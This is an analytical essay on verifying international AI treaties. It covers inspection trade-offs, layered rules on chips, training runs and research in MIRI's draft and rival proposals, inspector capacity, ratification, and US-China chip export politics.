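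Ivanov's result did not depend much on whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This weakens one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that recent models look better on code because developers now train more on code. But the study covers only 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models. A more basic problem is that developers were free to improve pretraining throughout that period. Under a limit, they would move money and people from pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so *c* would probably rise. He also leaves aside the possibility that developers would deliberately inflate their loss. Both problems would make the slowdown smaller than he estimates.

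### Why a better inspection can make a state less safe

Governments could order their companies to open up if secrecy protected only profits, but it also protects military security. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this is why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even when both could save money. An inspection shows whether a state is keeping its promise, but it also shows how strong the state is, where its weapons are and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to catch cheating but too little to help an attacker, and for many weapons no such level exists.

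After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons early on but kept obstructing the UN inspectors, whose visits included presidential sites and security services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the units that protected Saddam Hussein. The following month, American officials admitted that US spies had worked on the inspection teams. Iraq had good reason to hide its guards and its weaknesses even when it had few banned weapons left, but its obstruction looked like proof of cheating.

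In AI, checking each object exposes different information. Counting chips reveals roughly how strong a state is and which buildings to sabotage. To show what a training run did, a developer may have to reveal its methods. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most weapons, because an inspector who reads training code may learn how to train a better model, while counting missiles in a silo doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better one. Testing a model puts its weights at risk. Inspectors with free access to a developer's offices could learn all of this, as well as which engineers to recruit.

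The trade-off also depends on what each government expects AI to do for it. An essay in War on the Rocks discusses an agreement that would make the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Both might want it if each expects development to continue, thinks a small lead won't become a lasting monopoly, and fears an emergency race to catch up more than it values concealment. But if a large lead is decisive, the leading state has much more to lose by showing its rival how it got ahead.

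### Can technology remove the trade-off?

Arms controllers have found ways to reduce the risk that inspections expose sensitive information. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from nuclear, chemical, biological and export agreements. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a state facing a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. Operators of an AI data center could similarly turn off the screens and let inspectors count chips and follow cables.

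Physicists at Princeton designed a way for inspectors to compare a nuclear warhead with a reference warhead by passing neutrons through both. The owner loads the detectors beforehand with the reverse of the expected image, and the inspectors choose which detector goes with which warhead. If the warheads match, every detector ends up with the same blank result, and the inspectors learn nothing except that they match. The team demonstrated the idea on metal cubes in 2016, but no treaty has used it.

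The shared data center that Harack and colleagues propose is meant to achieve the same result. It could re-run a piece of training and report only whether the output matched the developer's records. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, recommends starting early on secure methods for checking hardware and setting up an incomplete inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to. He thinks that with these preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking AI would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. The incomplete system may be more urgent than the secure methods, since Harack and colleagues' five years of effort would end long after OpenAI is likely to reach the range of loss that worries Pachocki.

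Technology of this kind could greatly reduce what a state reveals when it proves how much computation it did. It would help less with the objects at the bottom of the table's first column. The warhead test works because there is a genuine warhead to compare with, but nobody has a model that both sides accept as safe. A secure test can show that a model matches the declared one and whether it passed a given evaluation, but better cryptography won't improve the evaluation itself.

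Each side will also suspect that the other has hidden a backdoor in the checking equipment. Both must therefore be able to take sample devices apart, but the 2025 attack on Intel's and AMD's processors shows that a flaw can remain despite years of expert attention. The devices also can't report on chips that nobody has declared.

Sometimes a test's result is itself sensitive. If a sealed test reported only that a Chinese model had exceeded the agreed limit for hacking, Washington would know that China had such a model, though not how it worked, and might decide to steal it or hurry to build its own.

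## Why do treaty proposals regulate several objects at once?

Inspectors can count chips easily, but they learn little about danger from the count. They can't test models or watch developers closely without learning secrets. Most drafters therefore regulate several objects in one agreement, an approach called layering, so that one rule covers what another misses.

Governments already regulate several objects at once to control nuclear weapons. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised not to build a nuclear weapon, and international inspectors check this mainly by counting uranium and plutonium, since missing material is evidence that someone may be building a bomb. As a backup, exporters refuse to sell centrifuge parts to suspicious buyers, so a government that fools the inspectors still has to find the parts. Fences and guards around uranium stores have a separate aim,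 to prevent thefts that inspectors would discover only at the next count.

Dropping each of these rules would cause a different problem. Without the backup, everything would depend on the inspectors. Without the evidence, the promise would still be in force, but nobody could tell whether others were keeping it. Without the guards, the checks on governments would still work, but terrorists would have an easier time.

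### How MIRI's draft fits together

The central promise in the draft by Scher and colleagues is that no party will develop superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could do little with that promise alone, because waiting until a system tested positive would be too dangerous. The draft therefore treats any unauthorized development over its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Most of its 15 articles set out those limits and the means of checking them. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same thresholds.

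| Rule | What the parties must do | Gap it closes | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Train nothing above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and get approval above 10<sup>22</sup> | Nobody can safely test for superintelligence | Main limit |
| Existing chips | Within 120 days, place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site | Inspectors can't check runs on chips they don't know about | Evidence |
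| New chips | Let inspectors track AI chips from the factory to a declared site | A list of existing chips goes out of date | Evidence and backup |
| Chip use | Accept inspectors, cameras and repeat runs of declared work | A chip count doesn't show what the chips compute | Evidence |
| Research | Stop work that makes training much cheaper or monitoring harder | Better methods let small clusters do what only large ones could do before | Backup |
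| Non-parties | Refuse by default to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment | The other rules bind only members | Backup |

Half of these rules concern chips, which are harmless by themselves. The chip rules are mainly a way to detect whether anyone is breaking the limit on training runs. Owners would keep their chips, and a company that had to move its 40 chips to a larger site could still use them remotely. But the burden of proof would fall on owners, who would have to switch off a site's chips if inspectors couldn't establish what the chips were doing.

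The rule on new chips is also a backup. The United States and China could jointly limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that a party that left the agreement and started a forbidden run would have fewer chips to use.

The agreement regulates several objects to serve one aim, preventing loss of control. None of its articles is mainly aimed at misuse. The drafters point out that a halt would also help against misuse and mass unemployment, but the draft doesn't require anyone to protect model weights from theft, and a gang could keep using the open models it already has.

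### Taking out one rule at a time

In this thought experiment, a government has signed the draft but secretly wants a frontier model. It owns the hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s and can remove one rule from the draft.

If a treaty drops its limit on training runs, a developer can train the model openly in just under three months. Inspectors would count the developer's chips, film the building and record the training run, but the run would be legal.

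Without the rule on existing chips, the government can hide its chips instead. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The government could therefore spread 50,000 H100s across 50 buildings, with 1,000 in each. At full efficiency, these would pass the cap in 14 hours and finish the frontier model in less than six months. If slow connections cut their efficiency to a quarter, they would take a little over two days to pass the cap and nearly two years to finish the frontier model.

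Without the rule on new chips, the government could declare every chip it owned at signing and later, with a factory's help, take more without changing the original inventory. Old chips could be diverted too, so the draft counts a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. Otherwise, the managers of the 100,000-chip site could falsely report 5% of the chips as broken and move 5,000 working ones to another building, where they would reach the cap in six days.

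Removing the checks on chip use would be the quickest way to cheat, because no chips would have to move. Parties must update their chip registers every 90 days. The site can complete a run at the cap in about seven hours, so its managers could do about 310 such runs between two updates, and both updates would still be accurate.

Without the research rule, the government wouldn't have to cheat. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run within the cap would match the frontier model after about five years. The research rule also protects the evidence that inspectors rely on. Better methods of distributed training would make scattered small clusters more useful, and chips that draw less power would be harder to find from electricity records. New ways of making chips could move production to factories that nobody monitors. The draft therefore restricts chip design and manufacturing as well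 as algorithms.

Finally, removing the rule on non-parties would let a company move beyond the treaty's reach. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The draft forbids members to fund, host or otherwise assist banned research, so each government is responsible for the part on its territory. But if the third country stayed outside the treaty and could buy chips freely, the company could move its whole project there.

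The draft also controls sales of other advanced chips to non-parties, partly because some can do AI work. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a non-party would need 30,000 to 100,000 ordinary PCs to match 10,000 H100s. Connecting them for training would be very difficult, but a government with no other source of chips might try.

A government that wanted more capable AI quickly would gain most if the treaty didn't limit training runs or didn't check how chips are used. If the treaty didn't restrict research, a government willing to wait could gain nearly as much without violating it.

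### Why adding rules does not always add safety

Getting better at detecting one kind of cheating doesn't help much if a government can choose another. Suppose inspectors would detect hidden old chips with a probability of 80%, diverted new chips with 90% and forged records at a declared site with 60%. A government trying to avoid detection would forge the records, and its chance of getting caught would stay at 60% even if the inspectors became perfect at finding hidden chips.

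A backup is more useful when it works against every route. A whistleblower could expose a secret project wherever its chips came from. If there is a 50% chance that somebody talks, and this doesn't depend on how well the inspectors do, the chance of detection rises to

1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

These probabilities are invented, but they show why Scher and colleagues give whistleblowers so much attention. Their draft voids any contract that forbids an employee to report a violation, and it requires parties to offer asylum to both the employee and their family.

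The calculation fails if both checks depend on the same people. China's 2013–2017 air pollution plan had emission reports, monitoring stations and local enforcement. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which did not answer to local officials. An AI agreement that left chip counts, safety tests and incident reports to one ministry could have the same weakness.

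Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft have a shared weakness of this kind. These visits to suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, require the consent of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council votes to stop it.

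*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a stronger inspection rule. A 15-member council governs its international agency and can order an inspection by simple majority. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and elected states hold the other ten. This rule would catch more violations by the great powers if they signed. The council of two is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, since neither can be outvoted on an inspection of its own military sites.

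The newer draft compensates by having both governments run their own verification. The technical body must give each of them everything it learns, unfiltered, and they can add what their intelligence services find. This works as a backup between two rivals because each has a strong reason to look for cheating by the other. It would be less reliable if both decided that the agreement no longer suited them.

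Both versions allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one country. Even if inspectors had the addresses of all 50 hidden buildings, they would need two and a half years to visit them. But a single discovery might be enough to prove the violation, and 24 hours is too short to move 1,000 chips out of a watched building unnoticed.

All the rules could also fail together if a party withdrew. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A state leaving to build superintelligence has no reason to comply, and sanctions may fail to stop it, as they failed with North Korea. Scher and colleagues mention firmer options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license.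 These would be better backups because they would still work after the departing state stopped cooperating.

### What other drafters combine

Belfield proposes four institutions, and access to chips is a reason to join each. National regulators would assess the risk of large training runs beforehand, check the developer's security, collect reports from data centers and eventually decide whether a model may be released. An International AI Agency would align these national rules and monitor compliance. The Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states that did not meet its standards. The United States, its allies and their leading companies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint project.

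All three reasons for layering apply here. Reports from data centers provide evidence about training runs. The chip agreement is a backup, because a government that ignores the agency loses its supply of chips. The security rules serve a separate aim, preventing theft and misuse, and the joint project would reduce competition between Western companies.

Belfield compares the joint project with development by private companies or by one national government. He ranks it best on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgment, and he admits the field has no consensus. He rules out a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable". The project could therefore end the race among its members but still speed up the race with China, although he thinks it would be less provocative than a purely American effort.

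Belfield starts from a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and expects it to rise, so that it always covers only the few largest models. MIRI's threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. The thresholds move in opposite directions because Belfield wants governments to supervise whoever is at the frontier, while MIRI wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. This difference also explains why only MIRI needs a research rule. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, possibly 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, and accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if that changed. Scher and colleagues see an early sign of such a change in OpenAI's o-series models, which gain ability from extra computation at inference.

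The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues uses a training compute threshold to select which models to scrutinize. Public safety institutes would test the models above the threshold, and accredited private auditors would examine the developers' security and management. The management audits are a backup for the tests, which are still immature. The security audits mainly serve the separate aim of preventing misuse by anyone who steals a model.

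Cloud companies would supply evidence by reporting how much compute their customers use. A developer that owns its data center would not appear in those reports, so the treaty adds sales records, energy monitoring and inspections. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible of the available methods and special hardware the least. Their recommendations include no research limits. Each state would enforce the treaty on its own developers, so a government that wanted its national champion to win would also decide whether to pause that champion's model.

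They also refuse to exempt an international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which they review, would reserve training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A single laboratory is easier to monitor than ten companies, but it would still need monitoring by someone outside it.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, focuses more on what AI systems and developers do. It proposes a 20-year moratorium on superintelligence, with bans on AI that improves other AI and on systems able to escape their environment. Developers would need licenses for models above certain sizes, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and be able to shut them down. The bans on conduct back up the size limits, because a small model could also help build a better one.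 Politically independent regulators would enforce much of this, which is a weakness in China, where the Communist Party can overrule any regulator. A more realistic model may be China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors already work alongside Party-controlled agencies.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes capping training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and operation at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. The operation cap equals the top speed of 100,000 H100s, so it would leave room for a great deal of automated research. But it would still apply to a dangerous model that somebody had already trained, a backup that MIRI's draft lacks.

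*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a national strategy, not a draft treaty. It calls for tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Each measure addresses a different way of getting a capable model. The three authors expect the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers, since rivals would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. This deterrence requires no shared inspectors, but a government might mistake a rival's data center for a bid for dominance and attack it.

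| Proposal | Main aim | Objects | Thresholds | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Prevent loss of control | Chips, data centers, training runs, developers' research | 10<sup>22</sup>, 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | Council of the United States and China; parties acting alone if necessary |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Prevent loss of control | Same | Same | International agency with a 15-member council |
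| Belfield | Prevent misuse and unsafe development | All five | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, rising | National regulators, an international agency and chip exporters |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Prevent loss of control and misuse | All five | Set by safety institutes | Each state, advised by the institutes |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prevent loss of control | Training runs, models, developers, cloud data centers | Licenses by model size | National regulators under a treaty |
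| *Keep the Future Human* | Prevent loss of control | Training runs and running models | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP; 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | Governments, by law and treaty |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Prevent misuse and a bid for dominance | Chips, weights, models | None | Each state, by threat of sabotage |

The proposals with two aims regulate models and developers directly, because chip rules do little against misuse. MIRI needs few rules on models because it wants to prevent dangerous ones from being built.

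### When a narrow proposal is enough

Some drafters put nearly everything into one rule. The main provision of *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is a ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. Such a treaty is easy to explain, and legislators can see what they are voting for.

Miotti and Wasil's ban is broader in practice than its central rule suggests. Scholefield and colleagues give its threshold as 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which one H100 reaches in 29 days at 40% utilization. To enforce the ban, governments would have to know what individual chips were doing, so they would need most of MIRI's chip rules and a stricter version of some. Miotti and Wasil would have an international organization do the monitoring, so much of the complexity is in that organization's work rather than in the central rule.

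Robert Trager and colleagues propose a different way to keep an agreement simple. In their plan, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an international body would certify that a state's own regulation met common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The body would assess the state's regulator, and the regulator would oversee the companies, so foreign inspectors would not have to enter laboratories. This could work well against criminals, whom most governments want to stop anyway. It would do less in a race, where a government may be glad if its regulator overlooks violations.

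The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best case for leaving a gap on purpose. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. Testing moved underground, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before. The treaty did little to limit the arms race, but it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, because an underground test releases far less of it.

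A narrow AI agreement can pass the same test if it reduces its chosen harm even when everyone exploits what it leaves unregulated. A duty to test dangerous models before publishing their weights would qualify, because criminals would have fewer powerful models to download even if developers kept racing in private. A ban on chip sales to countries without a chip industry would also do some good on its own. A training cap meant to prevent loss of control would not, because a hidden cluster or a better algorithm could still produce the kind of model the cap was supposed to prevent.

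Narrow agreements can also be the first pieces of a larger system. Scher and colleagues expect governments to split their draft into several treaties, as governments did when regulating nuclear weapons. As a first stage, they suggest that the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Legal scholars cited by Scholefield and colleagues prefer a framework convention, like the one on climate change, in which states agree on general goals and add detailed protocols later.

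Adopting the parts of an agreement years apart could be a problem. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for thirteen years before states settled its model agreement on inspections. If training efficiency tripled every year, a compute cap adopted thirteen years before its inspections began would by then allow models that had once required 1.6 million times as much compute. Uranium centrifuges had no comparable gain in productivity during the agency's thirteen-year delay.

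## What does regulating several objects cost?

Every object an agreement covers needs a definition, inspectors who know what to look for, and a domestic agency to enforce the rule. The rules also depend on one another. MIRI's drafters, for example, chose their limit on unmonitored chips to fit their limit on training runs, so a new kind of chip can require revising both.

### One new chip

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains 20 definitions, and seven passages leave details to unwritten annexes. After the treaty takes effect, a designer might produce a chip that trains models well with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit or 8-bit ones. The draft measures a cluster by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each number, so four 4-bit operations count as much as one 16-bit operation. For training runs, however, it counts every operation in full. A cluster of the new chips at the limit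 of 16 H100-equivalents, running at half of top speed as the drafters assume, could therefore reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about one year, instead of the four years it would need with 16-bit numbers.

To restore the four years, the treaty's technical body would have to lower the limit to four H100-equivalents, and much of the treaty would have to change with it.

| Provision | What would have to change | Who could change it |
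|---|---|---|
| Cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents becomes 4 | The technical body's director for 30 days, then the United States and China together |
| Chip registers | Owners of clusters between the old and new limits must declare them and move them to monitored sites | Each party, in the register that it must update every 90 days |
| Annexes on chips and factories | Add the new chip and the plants that make it | Technical body, subject to veto |
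| Approved training techniques | Accept or refuse 4-bit training | Technical body, subject to veto |
| Checks on chip use | Inspectors need the new chips to repeat declared work | Technical body, subject to veto |
| Restricted research | Decide whether anyone may design a better version | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because two articles are inconsistent. The article on research requires the technical body to follow the procedure in Article III, but Article III's list for ordinary changes omits the research article. Only its emergency procedure mentions research. This is probably a drafting mistake that lawyers would catch, but a longer treaty has more places for such mistakes.

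The veto is a bigger problem, because the country whose company designed the chip, whether China or the United States, would have a reason to delay the new limit. The draft counts designing a more efficient AI chip as restricted research, so the other country might also treat the chip as evidence of a violation. A treaty that only required developers to test models before publishing the weights would not need to be updated for the new chip.

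### How many inspectors?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. In 2023, its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Dividing the 2023 days by the 2024 checks gives roughly five days per check.

The MIRI draft requires continuous verification at every declared chip cluster. If human inspectors did all of this work, 14,000 inspector-days would keep one American and one Chinese inspector at each of 19 sites for a year with one shift a day, or at each of six sites with three shifts. Sites need inspectors at night too because the largest can finish a banned run within hours.

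The nuclear comparison holds only in part. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous this year as last year, and a government needs time to turn it into a bomb, so inspectors can leave and come back. Chips improve, and their owner can switch them to forbidden work in minutes. But most AI chips are in relatively few large sites, and cameras could do much of the monitoring. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Under the draft, though, people would also have to interview researchers and approve training code, and nuclear inspectors do nothing equivalent to approving code.

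Inspections can also become less frequent after states agree to them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) conducted 241 industry inspections a year before the Covid pandemic, but it planned only 210 for 2026. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, the Indian delegation (2025) urged the OPCW to return to 241 in 2027. An AI agency on MIRI's model could be more exposed to such cuts, because the United States and China would initially pay its whole regular budget and either could block an increase.

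### Disputes and ratification

Each rule gives the parties another thing to accuse each other of violating. Under the MIRI draft, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes on unauthorized projects that exceed its training limits, so a dispute over how to count 4-bit operations could in principle lead to an attack on a data center.

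Exceptions also cause disputes. Inspecting each object exposes different secrets, so the draft lets technical equipment replace some of the foreign inspectors at sensitive sites such as military data centers. This makes the treaty easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept, but the drafters admit that others may find it unfair.

Regulating more objects also creates more opponents at home. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A senator might accept a chip register but still vote against the treaty because it limits research, or because the government would have to compensate owners whose chips it took.

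Arms control gives some idea of the delay. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years, and it took effect more than three years after they signed it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty has only five articles. Negotiators finished the text in ten days in July 1963 because they had given up on banning underground tests, which would have required inspectors, and the treaty was in force by October. Comparing the two treaties overstates the effect of complexity, since the Soviet Union broke up before START I took effect and talks on a test ban had begun in 1958.

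### Who would enforce it at home?

A treaty that covers chips, models and research would need several agencies in each country to act together. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls chip exports, while its testing center, CAISI, evaluates models but can't stop a release. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in a top-secret setting since 2024. The National Security Agency knows the most about cyberattacks.

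In China, the internet regulator approves AI services, the planning commission oversees computing infrastructure, and the industry ministry sets technical standards. The foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but can't give orders to any of these agencies.

The Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap", because in both countries the people who can test a frontier model usually lack the power to act on what they find. It argues that this gap can prevent an agreement even when both leaders want one. The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, relied on diplomats and White House staff with little technical support, and the channel did not continue under the next president. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of CAISI after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

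A narrow agreement would need fewer of these agencies. An agreement on chip exports, for example, could rely mostly on the Commerce Department and its Chinese counterpart. An agreement on all five objects would first require each government to decide which agency leads, and neither has done so.

### Do more layers always make cheating harder?

Supporters of layering can answer that the extra trouble buys security. Suppose a government wants to complete a forbidden run at a declared site. It must get past cameras, a power meter and inspectors who repeat samples of its work, and it has a 30% chance of evading each. If the three checks fail independently, its chance of evading all of them is

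0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or less than 3%. A fourth check of the same quality would cut that to 0.8%.

The fourth check may add less if the budget is fixed, because spreading the same staff over four checks could make each one easier to evade. If the chance of evading a single check rose to 40%, the chance of evading all four would be 2.6%, almost the same as with three checks.

A shared weakness does more damage. All of these checks take place at declared sites, so none of them works on chips that nobody has declared. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the government has a large enough hidden stock and that nobody finds it. With the original three checks, its chance of success becomes

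0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 0.22.

The real chance of evasion is then eight times the simple product. A fourth check at the declared sites would lower it only to 21%, and further checks there could never bring it below 20%. Halving the chance of a hidden stock would lower the chance of evasion to 12%.

These probabilities are invented, but the hidden stock of chips may well exist. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. By their figures, 1,000 of these chips running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed could reach the training cap in 12 days. Inspectors would therefore do better to investigate sales records, repair shops and smuggling networks than to install a fourth device in a building they already watch.

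Institutions can share a weakness in the same way. Red-teamers, who look for ways a plan could fail, have examined how ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, with its licenses for large models, would work in China. The plan has several layers of oversight, but many of them depend on officials who might want the same laboratory to succeed. A provincial government that sees a laboratory as its regional champion could help it shape a safety assessment, delay an inspection and filter the information that reaches Beijing. The laboratory could train several models below the licensing threshold and merge them into a stronger one, while its own oversight committee certified that each model complied with the rules.

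The critics also think the plan deals with defection too late. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, and that reason weakens as its own chip industry grows. *A Narrow Path* doesn't address the danger of a state breaking away until its next phase, after the treaty system is in place.

The same critics think some of these faults can be fixed. They would offer benefits such as market access from the start, and have an international body send equipment and trainers to local regulators, who would then be easier to observe. China's central government can also make companies comply when it chooses to. A defender of the plan could add that a simpler treaty would involve the same local officials and provide fewer chances to catch them. That is a fair answer only if some of the checks bypass the province.

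### Adding the rules in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical six-stage path. After opening declarations, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including what hardware the systems run on and where it is. They would also notify each other before major training runs. Binding limits would come later, once both sides had tested the methods for checking chip use.

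The early reports would be useful even if they contained little new information, because the two governments might discover that they count FLOP differently and could resolve the difference before anyone could call it a violation. But the governments might stop at the reports, because the sketch has no dates and nothing in the early stages obliges anyone to continue.

The drafters also stage the search for existing chips, and here they do give dates.

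| Cluster size in H100s | When authorities should have found it | Time it needs to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

This is a sensible way to save effort, because authorities would find each cluster at about the time it could first do harm, but it leaves almost no margin. A cluster of the new 4-bit chips rated at 100 H100-equivalents would need only 58 days for its run and could finish six weeks before the deadline. The timetable also conflicts with the draft treaty, which gives parties 120 days to declare all clusters above the limit. A government that followed the drafters' own schedule could be in breach for more than a year.

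### Framework conventions, annexes and separate treaties

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think that a framework convention may be the most workable form for an AI agreement. It starts with general duties and adds protocols later, so states that disagree about much else could join early, and the specific rules could wait until people understood the technology better.

A follow-up agreement can take effect long after its parent convention. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement took effect 22 years after it. The two main protocols on biological diversity took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took only months, probably partly because a small number of companies made most of the harmful chemicals and could develop substitutes. Few companies make AI chips, too, but a developer that wants a stronger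 model has no harmless substitute to sell.

Villalobos and Maas accept that a vague convention could be useless. They propose a hybrid that sets detailed duties and verification from the start wherever states already agree, and lists protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste similarly regulated shipments in detail and left liability for later. The hybrid seems clearly better than a pure framework, but a deadline can only make governments negotiate, and a state that dislikes the protocol on training runs can still refuse to ratify it.

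Technical annexes address a smaller problem. The treaty could state the duty to declare large clusters and leave the number 16 to an annex that officials can change without new ratification. Changing an annex can still be slow when members may object. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a type of nerve agent not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The change that added such agents took effect in June 2020, 27 months later. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would grow about twelvefold in that time. MIRI's emergency procedure is much faster, but it lets one official change a limit that legislators thought they had settled.

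Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements for their own draft. Separate agreements would keep a dispute over chips from delaying a rule on dangerous open models. Villalobos and Maas worry that states could split into one group around the United States and another around China, each with its own rules. The treaties could limit this fragmentation by sharing one annex of definitions, so that officials would need to redefine a chip only once, but a mistake in that annex would weaken every treaty that used it.

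## When does an object chosen for one aim work against another?

A rule can serve one aim and damage another. For instance, a limit on pretraining loss might slow a race but push developers towards riskier reinforcement learning. Sometimes the conflict comes from the regulated object itself, as with chips that can both train and run models, however a treaty is worded. In other cases the rule is poorly drafted, and a better one would remove most of the conflict.

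### Denying chips and offering them

A country that slows down alone wants to keep chips from its rival, so some American supporters of pacing want the strictest possible controls, as Rhodium Group explains. But if the United States and China are to slow down together, denying China chips gives it a reason to refuse.

Amodei faced this conflict between aims in September. His essay called for coordination with China but also asked Washington to deny it chips and chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma, in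 which one country takes a step it considers defensive, and others see it as aggression and arm in response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for not considering this dilemma.

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks denying China chips will eventually make it more willing to accept limits on AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recalls that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Asia Society described technical support at those talks as thin. McGuire would tighten the controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Beijing would then welcome limits on AI because they would also restrain a rival it could no longer catch.

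Even if Chinese progress stopped, the American lead could grow by only one month per month, so McGuire's plan would take 10 to 16 months to reach its target. If China kept advancing at half the American pace, it would take 20 to 32 months. Anyone who expects dangerous AI by 2028 can hardly wait that long for negotiations to start. A country two years ahead might also see little reason to accept limits on itself.

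Other specialists would loosen the controls. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Paul Triolo expects a public strategy of denial to make technical talks harder, and the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider trading the controls for a safety pact. Such a trade would be a version of what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called a "strategy of leverage", in which Washington uses AI exports to win concessions.

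Recent events don't settle the argument. The two presidents agreed on the September safety channel and the November understanding on military AI while chip controls were in force, so denying China chips is compatible with modest agreements. But neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI. Nor has anyone properly tested offering chips as a reward. When Trump announced the sale of H200 chips in December 2025, he seems to have got nothing from China in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

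Chinese companies, at least, would value the reward. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes executives at Tencent and DeepSeek who called the shortage of advanced chips their most serious problem. The Chinese government is less eager and has discouraged such purchases. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that the government would exclude some approved chips from subsidies.

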